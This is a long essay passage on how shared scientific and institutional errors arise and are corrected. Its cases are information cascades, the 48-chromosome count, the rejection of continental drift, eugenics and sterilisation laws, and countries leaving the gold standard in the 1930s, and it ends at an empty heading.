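Most people who taught that humans have 48 chromosomes had never counted any. Glass admits he put the number in one of his textbooks. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can repeat an error this way, through an information cascade.

Suppose doctors decide one after another whether a new treatment works. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. Each can also see what earlier doctors decided, but not the evidence they had. A doctor who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own private evidence.

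The first doctor has only their own evidence, so they follow it. The second doctor also follows their own evidence, because the first doctor's choice either agrees with it or merely balances it. Anyone watching can therefore work out what evidence both doctors had.

If the first two doctors agree, the third has two pieces of evidence for their choice and at most one against it, and should join them whatever his or her own evidence suggests. Later doctors therefore learn nothing new from the third doctor's choice, so the fourth and everyone after are in the same position as the third. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third doctor relies on his or her own evidence, as the first did.

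The first two are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. They disagree the other 4/9 of the time, which only restarts the process. The chance that the line finally settles on the wrong answer is therefore

(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5

By the tenth doctor, there is a 98% chance that everyone has started copying. Once they have, a thousand doctors who agree are wrong as often as ten. If 101 doctors had voted on their private evidence instead, their majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. A line of 101 doctors has just as much evidence in total, but copying keeps nearly all of it private.

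In a laboratory experiment published in 1997, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt asked volunteers to guess in turn which of two urns was being used. Each volunteer privately saw one ball drawn from the urn and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades, in which volunteers followed the earlier guesses even when their own ball suggested the other urn, formed in most of the rounds where the draws made one possible. Some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

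A cascade is easy to break because so little evidence supports it. However many doctors in the line agree, their agreement is worth only two pieces of evidence, so the odds that they are right are 4 to 1. A doctor whose own evidence contradicts them and is right nine times in ten should dissent, because that evidence gives odds of 9 to 1 against them. If the others know how good that evidence is, the next doctor should follow the dissenter, whatever their own evidence suggests.

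Biologists similarly gave up the count of 48 human chromosomes quickly after one careful paper. But the cascade model fits the textbook writers better than the cytologists. The model assumes that people disregard their own evidence and can't see anyone else's, but Hsu counted 128 cells, and cytologists published photographs. In the model, publishing evidence prevents a cascade, but only if readers' expectations don't affect what they see in it.

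### Sharing results too quickly

In Kevin Zollman's models of research communities, scientists can settle on the wrong answer even when they share their evidence fully. Each scientist chooses between two methods, uses whichever currently looks better, and reports the results to everyone they are connected to. They all then revise their estimates by the rules of probability. Using one method produces no evidence about the other, so if early results make the better method look worse to everyone, they all stop using it and nobody gathers the evidence that would change their minds.

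A simplified example shows why connections matter. An established treatment is known to cure half of patients, and a new one actually cures 60%. Five hospitals each try the new treatment on ten patients and abandon it for good if it seems to cure fewer than half.

| | Hospitals pool their results | Hospitals keep results to themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given hospital abandons the better treatment | 5.7% | 16.6% |
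| Chance that all five abandon it | 5.7% | about 1 in 8,000 |

Pooling results makes each hospital less likely to choose the worse treatment, because 50 patients are better evidence than ten, but when the pooled results are misleading, all five hospitals make the same mistake. Hospitals that keep their results to themselves make more mistakes, yet at least one almost always continues with the better treatment and could later persuade the others. The hospitals could get most of both benefits by sharing their results while one of them agreed to keep testing the treatment that looked worse.

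Zollman also argued in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) that stubborn scientists, who need a lot of evidence to change their minds, can protect a fully connected community because some of them keep working on the unpopular method. But if stubborn scientists also communicate poorly, the community may take far too long to agree on anything.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that this danger is mostly limited to small communities and choices between nearly equal options. The hospital example also fits this reply. If the new treatment cured 70% of patients, the five hospitals that pooled their results would abandon it only about one time in a thousand. If it cured 60% but twenty hospitals pooled their results, they would abandon it about two times in a thousand. Since nobody knows in advance how much the treatments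 differ, Rosenstock and colleagues were wary of using the model to advise scientists to communicate less.

Zollman used the ulcer case as a historical example, arguing that Palmer's study was so widely read and convincing that researchers abandoned the bacterial hypothesis, and that less communication might have prevented this. Bartosz Radomski, Dunja Šešelja and Kim Naumann tested this account in *Rethinking the History of Peptic Ulcer Disease* (2021) by searching the medical literature from the ten years before Palmer's paper. They found that researchers had already abandoned the hypothesis. If they are right, Palmer confirmed an existing belief, as the cytologists who counted 48 did, and the case gives little support to the idea that scientists communicated too much.

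In the chromosome case, there is some evidence that the laboratories communicated too little. Soviet scientists were using weak salt solutions to treat dividing cells in 1934, eighteen years before Hsu's accident. Ferguson-Smith blames the delay in human chromosome research partly on poor communication between East and West, and partly on Stalin's purge of geneticists. Western cytologists would have had clearer slides if they had learned of the method earlier, although Hsu's counts in 1952 suggest that some would still have counted 48.

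## How shared assumptions survive competition between institutions

The laboratories that counted 48 human chromosomes all repeated one wrong number. Institutions can also share an error without copying a result, if their members judge evidence by the same assumptions. This happened in American geology between the 1920s and the 1960s, when most geologists rejected continental drift, the idea that the continents slowly move. No authority required them to reject it, and a university that backed it early would have earned a great deal of credit.

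### Wegener's evidence

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangea, and had since drifted apart. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, traces the idea back to 1596, when the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius wrote that earthquakes and floods had torn America away from Europe and Africa. But Wegener supported it with evidence from several sciences.

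The coasts on either side of the Atlantic roughly fit together, and belts of folded rock that stop at one coast continue on the other. Fossils of the same extinct plants and animals occur on continents now separated by oceans. Skeptic magazine gives the example of *Lystrosaurus*, a beaked animal the size of a bulldog that could not have swum across the Atlantic. Traces of an ice age that peaked about 280 million years ago are scattered over almost half the Earth, including the hottest deserts. On Wegener's map these traces clustered around the South Pole, which impressed even his critics, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*.

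Geologists had long known about the fossils. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess had argued that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled, and that land that once joined the continents had collapsed and become sea floor. By the early twentieth century this explanation was failing. Oreskes describes in *Continental Drift* how field mapping in the Alps and the Appalachians revealed far more folding than shrinkage could produce. Physicists had discovered that radioactive rocks generate heat, so nobody could assume the Earth was steadily cooling. Surveyors had also found that mountains float on denser material, a balance called isostasy. Continental rock is lighter than the ocean floor, so a lost continent could not have sunk into it. Wegener concluded that the continents had once touched and had moved sideways.

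### Where geologists rejected drift, and why

American earth scientists almost all rejected continental drift, and some called it unscientific (Oreskes, 1999, *The Rejection of Continental Drift*). Europeans were more receptive, though not uniformly. *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007) reports that opinion in Germany ranged from violent rejection to active acceptance, while the French were sceptical. *What kind of revolution occurred in geology* places almost all the early support in the southern hemisphere, where the South African geologist Alexander du Toit became a leading advocate. Opinion was divided even there. Henry Frankel's history, *The Continental Drift Controversy*, has a chapter on the popularity of fixed continents in Australia.

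Reginald Daly, a professor at Harvard, was the strongest American supporter of continental drift. He urged his colleagues to take it seriously, though few did. His post left him free to dissent, but it gave geologists elsewhere no reason to agree with him.

Many accounts blame the rejection on the lack of a known mechanism, including *The reception of "Our Wandering Continents" (1937)*, Master's study of how geologists received du Toit's main book. Wegener thought tides and the Earth's rotation might push the continents along, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys easily showed that these forces were far too small. In 1929 Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, proposed that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the mantle, the layer beneath the crust, and that these carry the continents. This is close to the modern explanation. Oreskes notes that many geologists thought Holmes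 had found the cause, yet American opposition continued. Geologists in every country also faced the same lack of a mechanism, so it can't explain why Americans were more hostile than Europeans.

Oreskes argues that American geologists rejected continental drift because it seemed to violate standards they shared. One was the "method of multiple working hypotheses", named by T. C. Chamberlin of the University of Chicago. A good geologist was supposed to keep several explanations in mind and weigh the observations without favouring any of them. Americans associated this method with democracy and free debate. Wegener seemed to have started with a grand theory and then looked for evidence, which struck them as autocratic.

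They also had a particular theory of isostasy to protect. The English mathematician John Henry Pratt had proposed that the crust reaches down to the same depth everywhere, and that mountains stand higher because their rock is lighter. George Airy's rival theory gave mountains deep roots, like icebergs. Two American surveyors, John Hayford and William Bowie, used Pratt's version to predict the effects of isostasy across the United States with great precision. Drifting continents would squeeze the crust and make it thicker in some places than others, as in Airy's version, so many Americans concluded that the continents hadn't drifted. But as the philosophers Fano and Macchia point out in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties*, the fact that Pratt's theory explained the American measurements didn't show that Airy's could not.

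Geologists had learned to interpret the past by what they could observe in the present, a principle called uniformitarianism. For example, they inferred ancient climates from fossils by assuming that tropical places had always had tropical animals. Such inferences might fail if continents and oceans had once been arranged differently.

The philosopher Ronald Giere doubted that rules of method had this much influence. Chamberlin's son Rollin, also a Chicago geologist, listed eighteen objections to drift in 1926. His father's method required him to keep drift under consideration, but Giere argued that he cared more about defending his father's theory of how the Earth formed. Pellegrini cites a study that found that scientists who had published more were less likely to accept drift, which suggests that those with more to lose resisted more. This fits Giere's explanation, although the same scientists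 may also have absorbed their profession's standards most thoroughly. Pellegrini attributes the resistance to an old, general habit of thinking of the world as fixed, but that can't easily explain why Americans were more hostile than others.

### Whether the rejection was unreasonable

Fano and Macchia tried to calculate how probable continental drift should have seemed in the 1930s. They estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if drift were true and if it were false. Dividing the first number by the second gives the factor by which that evidence should multiply the odds of drift.

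| Evidence | Likelihood if drift is true | Likelihood if drift is false | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of ancient climates | 0.9 | 0.1 | × 9 |
| Shared fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 | × 9 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 | × 9 |
| Fit of the coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 | × 2.25 |
| No direct evidence of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | ÷ 9 |
| Success of Pratt's theory | 0.4 | 0.9 | ÷ 2.25 |

Together these multiply the odds by 81. Fano and Macchia gave drift a starting probability of only 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, because it was speculative and conflicted with uniformitarianism. The evidence raises the odds to 81 to 19, or a probability of 81%. They concluded that it was irrational to reject drift, and that geologists should at least have pursued it.

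The result depends heavily on a few estimates. In 1933 the American geologists Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had once linked the continents and later sunk. Fano and Macchia reasonably gave this idea little weight, since the only evidence for the strips was the fossils they were supposed to explain, and such light rock should not have sunk. But many geologists accepted it. Someone who thought the strips gave the fossils an even chance of occurring without drift would multiply the odds of drift by 1.8 for the fossils instead of 9, and the final probability of drift would fall to 46%.

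Multiplying the factors also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but some of the evidence for ancient climates consisted of fossils. If climate and fossils counted as a single piece of evidence, the probability would be 32%.

Doubt about continental drift was therefore reasonable in the 1920s and early 1930s, especially before Holmes proposed his mechanism, but contempt was much harder to justify. Even a one in three chance that the continents had moved would have made drift one of the most important questions in geology, and worth some geologists' time.

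### How an assumption escapes criticism

The fossil estimates illustrate an argument by the philosopher Helen Longino. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, she observes that data and hypotheses are usually about different things. A fossil is an object in a rock, while the hypothesis of drift is about how continents moved over hundreds of millions of years. Logic alone doesn't connect the two, so a scientist also needs background assumptions. The same fossils multiply the odds on drift by nine for a geologist who assumes that strips of land can't sink, but by less than two for one who assumes that they might.

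Criticism can expose these assumptions. Two geologists who disagree about what the fossils show may discover that they also disagree about sinking land, and each must then defend a belief that had seemed too obvious to mention. But nobody has a reason to bring up an assumption that everyone holds. Eigi (2015) explains in *On the Social Nature of Objectivity* that critical discussion may work well against individual biases but leave those of the whole community hidden.

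Competition between institutions doesn't correct the assumptions they share. If two universities both accept Pratt's theory, each may try to apply it more accurately and gladly point out the other's mistakes in print, but neither gains by questioning the theory. Similarly, Punnett and Fisher could dispute how quickly sterilisation would work even though both based their calculations on a single gene.

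Longino's four conditions for effective criticism (places to voice it, public standards, uptake of criticism and equal intellectual authority) are meant to bring shared assumptions into the open. The standards must also be open to criticism. Equal authority rules out agreement that comes from political or economic power, or from excluding people who disagree, so it creates a duty to include all relevant points of view. It doesn't give an untrained person an equal say on every technical question.

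American geologists had places to debate continental drift and explicit standards for judging it, but those standards were much of the reason they rejected it. Longino notes that philosophers often list consistency with accepted theories as a mark of a good hypothesis. Drift failed that standard because it conflicted with Pratt's theory, which American geologists accepted. Longino contrasts this standard with a preference for novelty, which she finds among feminist critics of science who suspect that established theories reflect the prejudices of their makers. That preference would have favoured Wegener's hypothesis, but also many unsound ones.

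The philosopher of education Jon Levisohn (2001) objected that people tend not to notice their own background assumptions. A community whose members all share an assumption could therefore hold conferences, welcome criticism and treat everyone as equals without ever noticing it. Longino's conditions help dissenters get a hearing, but they can't ensure that the community has any. She can reply that such a community has left out a relevant point of view, but the community has to judge which points of view are relevant, and it will probably use the shared assumption to do so.

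### The magnetic evidence

The dissent that finally mattered came from specialists in a different field. Some rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form, and in the 1950s British geophysicists used this record to work out where the magnetic poles had been. Keith Runcorn, who led one of the groups, at first assumed that the poles had moved while the continents stayed still. If so, rocks from Europe and North America should have given the same path for the north pole. Instead they gave two paths that differed consistently, and the difference disappeared if the two continents had once been together. Runcorn changed his mind, but most geologists knew too little about rock magnetism to appreciate the result, according to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*.

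The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of currents in the mantle. He suggested that these currents pull the crust apart at mid-ocean ridges, where new sea floor forms and spreads outwards. Lawrence Morley in Canada, and Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, independently saw how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field reverses direction from time to time, so if new rock keeps forming at the ridges, the sea floor should have parallel stripes magnetised in opposite directions. The United States Navy had been paying for sea-floor surveys since the Second World War, and the survey data contained the stripes. Oreskes dates the confirmation to 1966.

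Within two years, researchers had combined these results into plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of rigid, moving plates that carry the continents. The stripes on the ocean floor were persuasive partly because they did not depend on the assumptions that had divided people over Wegener's evidence. Geologists could explain the fossils shared between continents by proposing land bridges that had since sunk, but they could not explain the stripes that way.

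In a survey of American geologists that Pellegrini cites, only 22% had accepted drift before 1961, but about 87% had done so by 1977. The survey also found that recent converts were as unfamiliar with the new research as those who still opposed the theory. Many of these converts presumably accepted it because their colleagues did. Plate tectonics met some of its fiercest opposition in the Soviet Union, where, according to the geophysicist John Milsom, Vladimir Beloussov dominated geology and tolerated no dissent. American geologists had rejected drift for decades even though no one had that kind of power over their field.

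### Why organisations grow alike

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become more similar even as the people running them try to change them. Their paper, *The iron cage revisited*, describes three ways this happens.

Organisations come under pressure from those they depend on, such as funders and governments. The Navy's money led oceanographers at separate institutions to collect the same kinds of data. The data happened to help geology, but the Navy chose the subject for military reasons, not to test Wegener's theory. Laws can have a similar effect. Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show that their products work in well-controlled studies, so rival companies design similar trials and could all miss a harm that such trials are bad at detecting.

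Organisations also imitate each other when they are unsure what to do. A small college in the 1920s that couldn't tell whether eugenics belonged in a biology course could see that Harvard and Columbia taught it. If it copied the course, it would also have acquired the course's assumptions, perhaps without anyone there asking whether they were true. Someone in an information cascade, by contrast, copies only an answer.

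The third route is professional training. Eigi recalls Michael Polanyi's example of a medical student who looks at chest X-rays while experts discuss them, and gradually learns to see what they see. Radiologists who learn this way will probably also overlook the same things, even if they work at rival hospitals. Oxford and Cambridge geneticists may have disagreed about heredity because they had different teachers. Training can spread correct beliefs just as well. Pellegrini attributes part of the success of plate tectonics to supporters of continental drift who took university posts and taught the next generation.

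In *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, Beckert (2010) argues that the same mechanisms can also make institutions diverge. Colonial powers, for example, could have copied their own political institutions abroad but deliberately built different ones. A science funder could likewise use its power to keep an unpopular approach alive, and Fano and Macchia recommend spending at least a little on heretical research. Funders therefore don't always make institutions more alike, but a field with only a few funders depends heavily on what they want.

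### The people who were absent

Sometimes every institution that holds an assumption excludes the people best able to challenge it. People whom officials classed as unfit did not write the eugenics textbooks, vote in the eugenics societies or sit on the boards that approved sterilisations. The lack of these critics was a source of error that the institutions shared, and another university or state legislature that also excluded them would have done little to correct it.

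Carrie Buck's case shows what such people might have contributed. Virginia's law let the board of the institution that held her decide whether to sterilise her, and her lawyer was a former member of that board. Officials took her pregnancy outside marriage as a sign of feeblemindedness. Buck later said that a relative of her foster parents had raped her. Her daughter Vivian, the last of Holmes's "three generations of imbeciles", later made her school's honour roll. The court had the facts about both mother and daughter wrong. If anyone had listened to Buck, she could have corrected some of those errors and said what the operation would mean to her.

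A fair-minded board might have tried to imagine her objections. The philosopher Justin Biddle argued in 2009 that Longino's account requires people so open to criticism that they could, in principle, examine all their own beliefs alone. Eigi replies that even such people would need others, because nobody can learn another point of view entirely from explicit statements. Someone can learn to balance a bicycle alone, but has to learn to ride in traffic by taking part in it. If Eigi is right, a well-meaning board of doctors would still have missed things that were obvious to the people in their institutions.

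Stephanie Solomon, drawing on the work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, argues that professional hierarchies and shared social assumptions limit where criticism in science comes from and what it is about. But experts sometimes learn from people outside the hierarchy. In the 1980s AIDS researchers were slow to take up patients' criticism of drug trials, but eventually they did. Patients knew, for example, that some participants shared their pills in case one of them was getting a placebo. Sharing pills made a trial's results unreliable, however carefully the researchers had designed it. Patients could make the researchers listen partly because the trials needed their cooperation, whereas the people in Virginia's institutions had no such power.

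### Different people and different assumptions

Including different kinds of people doesn't always bring in different assumptions. Most of the field-workers who collected family histories for the Eugenics Record Office were women, at a time when few women had scientific careers. But Davenport's office trained them and told them what to look for, so their presence did little to challenge his view of heredity. The Catholic hierarchy was entirely male, yet it rejected a moral assumption that socialists, conservatives and liberals had all accepted.

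People with different experience are most likely to bring different assumptions to a question when that experience bears on it. In the 1870s Edward Clarke, a Boston doctor, argued that higher education damaged women's health because the body had a limited supply of energy. Kuykendall notes that his evidence came from just seven women, and that feminist values influenced the criticism of his theory. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women doctors at the time, collected answers from 268 women and found little support for the idea that women needed regular rest. A man could have done the same survey, but Jacobi had better reason to doubt the theory. It is less clear how hiring more women would have led American geologists to question Pratt's theory of isostasy. Hiring geologists who had worked in South Africa might have, even if they were all men from similar families.

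Newcomers must also be able to join without first giving up what makes their view different. If a profession admits people only after years of training in its assumptions, or promotes only those who accept them, its members may come from every part of society and still make the same mistake. Existing members must then respond to what newcomers say. Du Toit had the relevant experience, and his 1937 book *Our Wandering Continents* gave a full account of the evidence for continental drift, but it had little effect in North America.

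## What ended the mistaken agreements

Most American geologists accepted continental drift within about ten years of the magnetic evidence that confirmed it. Eugenics declined more slowly. Its scientific claims lost support in the 1930s and its reputation collapsed after the Second World War, but several governments kept sterilising people under eugenic laws until the 1970s.

### The science loses support

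In 1928 the Medical Research Council, a British government funder, employed the doctor Lionel Penrose to investigate the causes of "mental deficiency" at an institution in Colchester, according to *Reception of Lionel Penrose’s Study on “Mental Deficiency” in 1930s Britain*. In 1938 Penrose published his report on 1,280 patients. *The development of Penrose's ideas in genetics and psychiatry* (1974) summarises two of its findings, that no sharp line separates mental deficiency from normality and that both genes and environment play a part.

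Penrose treated feeblemindedness as several conditions. Some patients had recognisable clinical conditions, such as microcephaly (an unusually small head), and in some cases of microcephaly he found evidence of a single recessive gene, the cause Davenport had imagined for feeblemindedness in general. Penrose called the remaining patients "sub-cultural". A review of his report, *A Clinical and Genetic Study of 1,280 Cases of Mental Defect*, notes that these patients had affected parents and siblings more often than the others did, and differed less from their families in ability. One would expect this if most of them were at the lower end of the ordinary range of ability, although families share homes as well as genes.

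These findings meant that a sterilisation programme could achieve little. The conditions that fitted Davenport's model were rare, and sterilising people with a rare recessive condition hardly reduces how common it is. The more common kind of deficiency did run in families, but not through a single gene that sterilisation could eliminate.

The survey came too late to start the decline of eugenics. Morgan, Jennings and Myerson's committee had already published their criticisms, and Parliament had refused to legalise sterilisation. Aylward and colleagues note that after this defeat the Eugenics Society gradually turned from campaigning for laws to supporting research on population. The survey may have had more influence on who led the field next. Kiladi's *A historical perspective on Lionel Penrose* reports that Haldane chose Penrose for the Galton Chair at University College London because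 of the survey. In 1945 Penrose took over the post, which Pearson and Fisher had held, and in 1954 he renamed its journal from *Annals of Eugenics* to *Annals of Human Genetics*.

In the United States, the Eugenics Record Office closed after its funder commissioned outside reviews. Allen describes two visits, in 1930 and 1937, by a committee that included the geneticist L. C. Dunn. After the first visit, the committee criticised the office for relying on its field-workers' subjective judgements. Its second report found that researchers had made very little use of the records, and that the office was spending too much on "a futile system for indexing" them. Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* instead describes a review in 1935, which found most of the office's work scientifically worthless and recommended that it stop campaigning for sterilisation and immigration restriction.

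The Carnegie Institution stopped funding the office on 31 December 1939. Allen attributes the closure to the second report, Davenport's retirement and Laughlin's declining health. Scientific criticism therefore succeeded only as the office was losing the two men who had defended it longest. By Allen's dates, this was nine years after the committee's first visit.

Geneticists held an international congress in Edinburgh in August 1939. An American science news agency had asked how the world's population could best be improved genetically, and Hermann Muller drafted most of the reply, which historians call the Geneticists' Manifesto. Twenty-three scientists eventually signed it, including Haldane, Huxley and Hogben. The manifesto argued that nobody could fairly compare people's heredity until everyone had roughly equal opportunities, and it rejected the doctrine that some races had better genes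 than others. The signatories had abandoned Davenport's factual claims and Laughlin's coercion, but they still believed that a society should try to improve its heredity, through voluntary use of birth control, sterilisation and artificial insemination.

### The Nazi programme and the laws that outlasted it

Germany's compulsory sterilisation law took effect in January 1934, and doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under the Nazi programme. Some American eugenicists admired the programme, and in 1936 the University of Heidelberg gave Laughlin an honorary degree. From 1939 German doctors also killed disabled patients. They had gassed more than 70,000 by August 1941 and went on to kill many more by starvation and drugs. Much of the evidence became public after the war, notably at the trial of doctors and officials in Nuremberg in 1946 and 1947.

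The dates partly separate the scientific causes from the political ones. Scientists had made their main criticisms before the war, so horror at these murders can't explain them, although opposition to Nazi race theory probably made some scientists more willing to speak out. But after the war, scientists began to avoid the word "eugenics" even though no new discovery about heredity had prompted the change. In his inaugural lecture, Penrose (1946) suggested that Galton would have emphasized propaganda less if he had foreseen how far some countries would take "race hygiene". Penrose thought the best antidote to such ideas was probably to spread established facts.

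Established facts did not end the sterilisations. Sweden widened its 1934 law in 1941, and the number of operations peaked in the late 1940s, after Germany's defeat. Between 1935 and 1975 Swedish doctors sterilised about 63,000 people, most of them women. Many wanted the operation, but officials made others accept it as a condition of leaving an institution or having an abortion. A new law requiring people's own consent took effect in 1976. North Carolina's Eugenics Board authorised about 7,600 sterilisations, most of them after 1945. Until 1974, Virginia kept the law under which it had sterilised Carrie Buck.

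North Carolina and Virginia kept sterilising people for about thirty years after the Second World War. Eugenics Archive says that American eugenic programmes continued unabated until their association with the Nazis discredited them. That may be true of the organised movement, but officials in these two states could continue because they had other reasons for sterilising people. They talked less about the population's genes and more about the cost of welfare and about people they considered unfit to bring up children, and neither argument had ever depended on Davenport's genetics.

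The sterilisation laws ended partly because courts and legislatures began to listen to the people affected. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilised two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had marked the consent form with an X. The family sued, and the case helped bring in federal rules on consent. The Relfs' lawyers wanted them to win, whereas Carrie Buck's lawyer had once sat on the board that wanted to sterilise her.

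### How countries escaped the gold standard

Under the gold standard, a central bank promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. This also fixed exchange rates between currencies. If gold flowed out of a country, the central bank had to raise interest rates and reduce the money supply, even if people were already losing their jobs.

In *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression*, Bernanke and James (1991) explain why the gold standard pushed prices down throughout the world. A country that was losing gold had to reduce its money supply, but a country that was gaining gold didn't have to increase its own. France's share of the gold held by the 24 countries they studied rose from 15% in 1928 to 32% in 1932, yet French prices fell too. Many central banks also had to hold gold worth about 40% of the money they issued, so losing 1 million francs'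 worth of gold could force a bank to withdraw 2.5 million francs from circulation (1/0.4). In countries on the gold standard, prices fell by about 13% a year in 1930 and 1931. This made debts harder to repay, and many banks failed.

Central bankers and politicians of both left and right defended the gold standard. *The Gold Standard and the Great Depression* (Eichengreen and Temin, 2000) describes a shared mentality that leaders reinforced by the way they talked to one another. In August 1931 Philip Snowden, the Labour chancellor, warned that leaving gold would halve British workers' standard of living. *Shocking Intellectual Austerity* (Morrison, 2016) found that only one member of Parliament openly argued for devaluing the pound in the six weeks before Britain did so. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote to a friend that many people privately agreed with him but he was "almost alone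 in openly saying so". In France, the left-wing Popular Front came to power in 1936 after promising not to devalue.

Governments everywhere had reason to fear leaving gold, because they had seen several countries in central Europe suffer ruinous inflation after doing so in the early 1920s. But this shared evidence was misleading in 1931, when prices were falling and a country could issue more money with little danger of hyperinflation.

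Britain left the gold standard in September 1931 during a run on the pound. By Morrison's account, the deputy governor of the Bank of England was trying to save the standard. He suspended it "temporarily" to prevent an election that he expected would remove its supporters from Parliament. The feared inflation did not come. By July 1932 the Bank had cut its interest rate from 6% to 2%, and even former defenders of gold had accepted the new policy. Twenty-five countries followed Britain in devaluing. The United States left the gold standard in 1933 and Belgium in 1935, while France and the Netherlands stayed on it until October 1936.

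Eichengreen and Temin give more credit to mass politics, which they think finally overcame the leaders' attachment to gold. The two accounts may describe different parts of the process, since voters' resistance to further hardship could weaken the policy even if few people asked to leave gold. If Morrison is right, though, Keynes had not won the argument before Britain left gold, and people changed their minds after seeing what happened.

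### Comparing countries that left with countries that stayed

The countries' different departure dates made it possible to compare them. Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, studied ten European countries. They compared the gold value of each country's currency in 1935 with its industrial production that year, giving both as percentages of their 1929 levels. The line that best fitted the data was

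production = 153.9 − 0.69 × currency value

If a country had kept its currency at the 1929 value of 100, the line predicts production of about 85, or 15% below its 1929 level. Britain's currency had fallen to 59, for which the line predicts production of about 113. The line accounts for just over half of the variation between countries. Belgium was an exception, probably because it had devalued only that year. Germany was also an exception. It kept the official value of its currency but controlled the movement of money across its borders.

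Bernanke and James made a similar comparison with more countries. These are their average changes in industrial production, in approximate percentages:

| | 1932 | 1933 | 1934 | 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries on gold | −18 | +9 | +3 | +1 |
| Countries off gold | −6 | +8 | +12 | +9 |

Countries off gold did better by about seven percentage points a year on average, though not in 1933. The two groups changed as more countries left gold, so the rows do not follow the same countries throughout.

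Neither comparison proves by itself that leaving gold caused the recovery, because countries with better prospects might have been more willing to leave. Eichengreen and Sachs answered that devaluation came before recovery in every case, and that a country's willingness to leave depended largely on its history. For example, the currency crises of 1922 to 1926 affected French opinion so strongly that governments would not consider devaluing until 1936. Bernanke and James also found that the countries that left in 1931 had been doing slightly worse than those that stayed longest, so they were not already recovering.

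Eichengreen and Sachs's comparison shows that Britain did better than France, but Bouscasse (2021) also points out in *Canst Thou Beggar Thy Neighbour?* that Britain might have gained partly by taking export sales from France. Eichengreen and Sachs thought this had happened to some extent, because countries that devalued also drew gold away from others. They argued that a coordinated devaluation would have helped everyone. Bouscasse estimates that a 30% devaluation raised a country's industrial production by 6% or 14% over three years, depending on the method, compared with a country that did not devalue. In Bouscasse's model, almost none of this gain came at other countries' expense.

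Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke (2024), in *The ends of 27 big depressions*, used several methods on data from 27 countries and also concluded that leaving the gold standard helped cause recovery. People began to expect prices to rise, which lowered the real cost of borrowing and encouraged spending. But output kept falling in several countries after they left, according to the American Economic Association's *Recovering from economic depressions* (2024). In Britain, according to *Devaluation, Exports, and Recovery from the Great Depression*, exports provided the first stimulus because the government did not make full use of its new monetary freedom until June 1932.

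Pluralism contributed directly to this correction because governments decided separately whether to stay on gold. A crisis in one country became close to an experiment, and others could see the outcome within a year or two. If one authority had controlled every currency, all countries would have stayed on gold or left it together, and nobody could have compared the results. Governments also largely agreed on what counted as success, since they all wanted more jobs and no runaway inflation.

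Eugenic laws also differed between countries, but comparing England with Virginia could not have settled that argument in the same way. Even on the eugenicists' own theory, a difference in the number of feebleminded people would have taken a generation to appear. The numbers also could not have shown whether the state was entitled to operate on people without their consent.

The gold standard also shows how one institution's mistake can harm others. France and the United States put pressure on other countries by accumulating gold. A country that tried to expand its money supply while staying on gold lost reserves and soon had to reverse course. It could protect itself only by leaving the system, so dissent was much riskier than a small change in policy would have been.

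### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. They selected 452 scientists from a group of 12,935 eminent researchers, all of whom had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They used software that groups articles by wording and subject terms to identify 3,076 small subfields where these 452 had recently worked. They then compared how publication changed after the death in these subfields and in similar ones whose leading scientist had not died.

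The number of articles by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by about 21% relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total rose by about 5%, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. The increase among non-collaborators was largest for influential articles, with a rise of about 38% in articles among the most cited 1%. Most of the extra articles came from researchers who had done little or no work in the subfield before.

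Few of the 452 scientists had formal power to exclude outsiders. In the five years before they died, only three sat on the government panels that judged grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. If so, researchers at unconnected universities could all avoid a subject for the same reason without anyone telling them to. Fewer outsiders also seemed to enter a subject when the scientist's co-authors held influential positions, but the evidence for this was weaker.

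The study does not show that the famous scientists were wrong. The newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's usual questions using newer ideas from elsewhere, and their work did not generally overturn what researchers already believed. They also published less in other subfields, so their total output did not increase. The study measured activity in small areas of biomedical research, which is very different from a belief that most of a profession shares.

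In the historical cases, people often changed their minds while they were still working. Hsu and Makino corrected their own chromosome counts. American geologists went from mostly rejecting continental drift to mostly accepting it in roughly sixteen years, probably too quickly for deaths and retirements to explain most of the change. Eugenics better fits Planck's view that new ideas prevail because their opponents eventually die. Fisher remained a eugenicist all his life, and British human genetics changed partly because Penrose succeeded him.

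### The five cases compared

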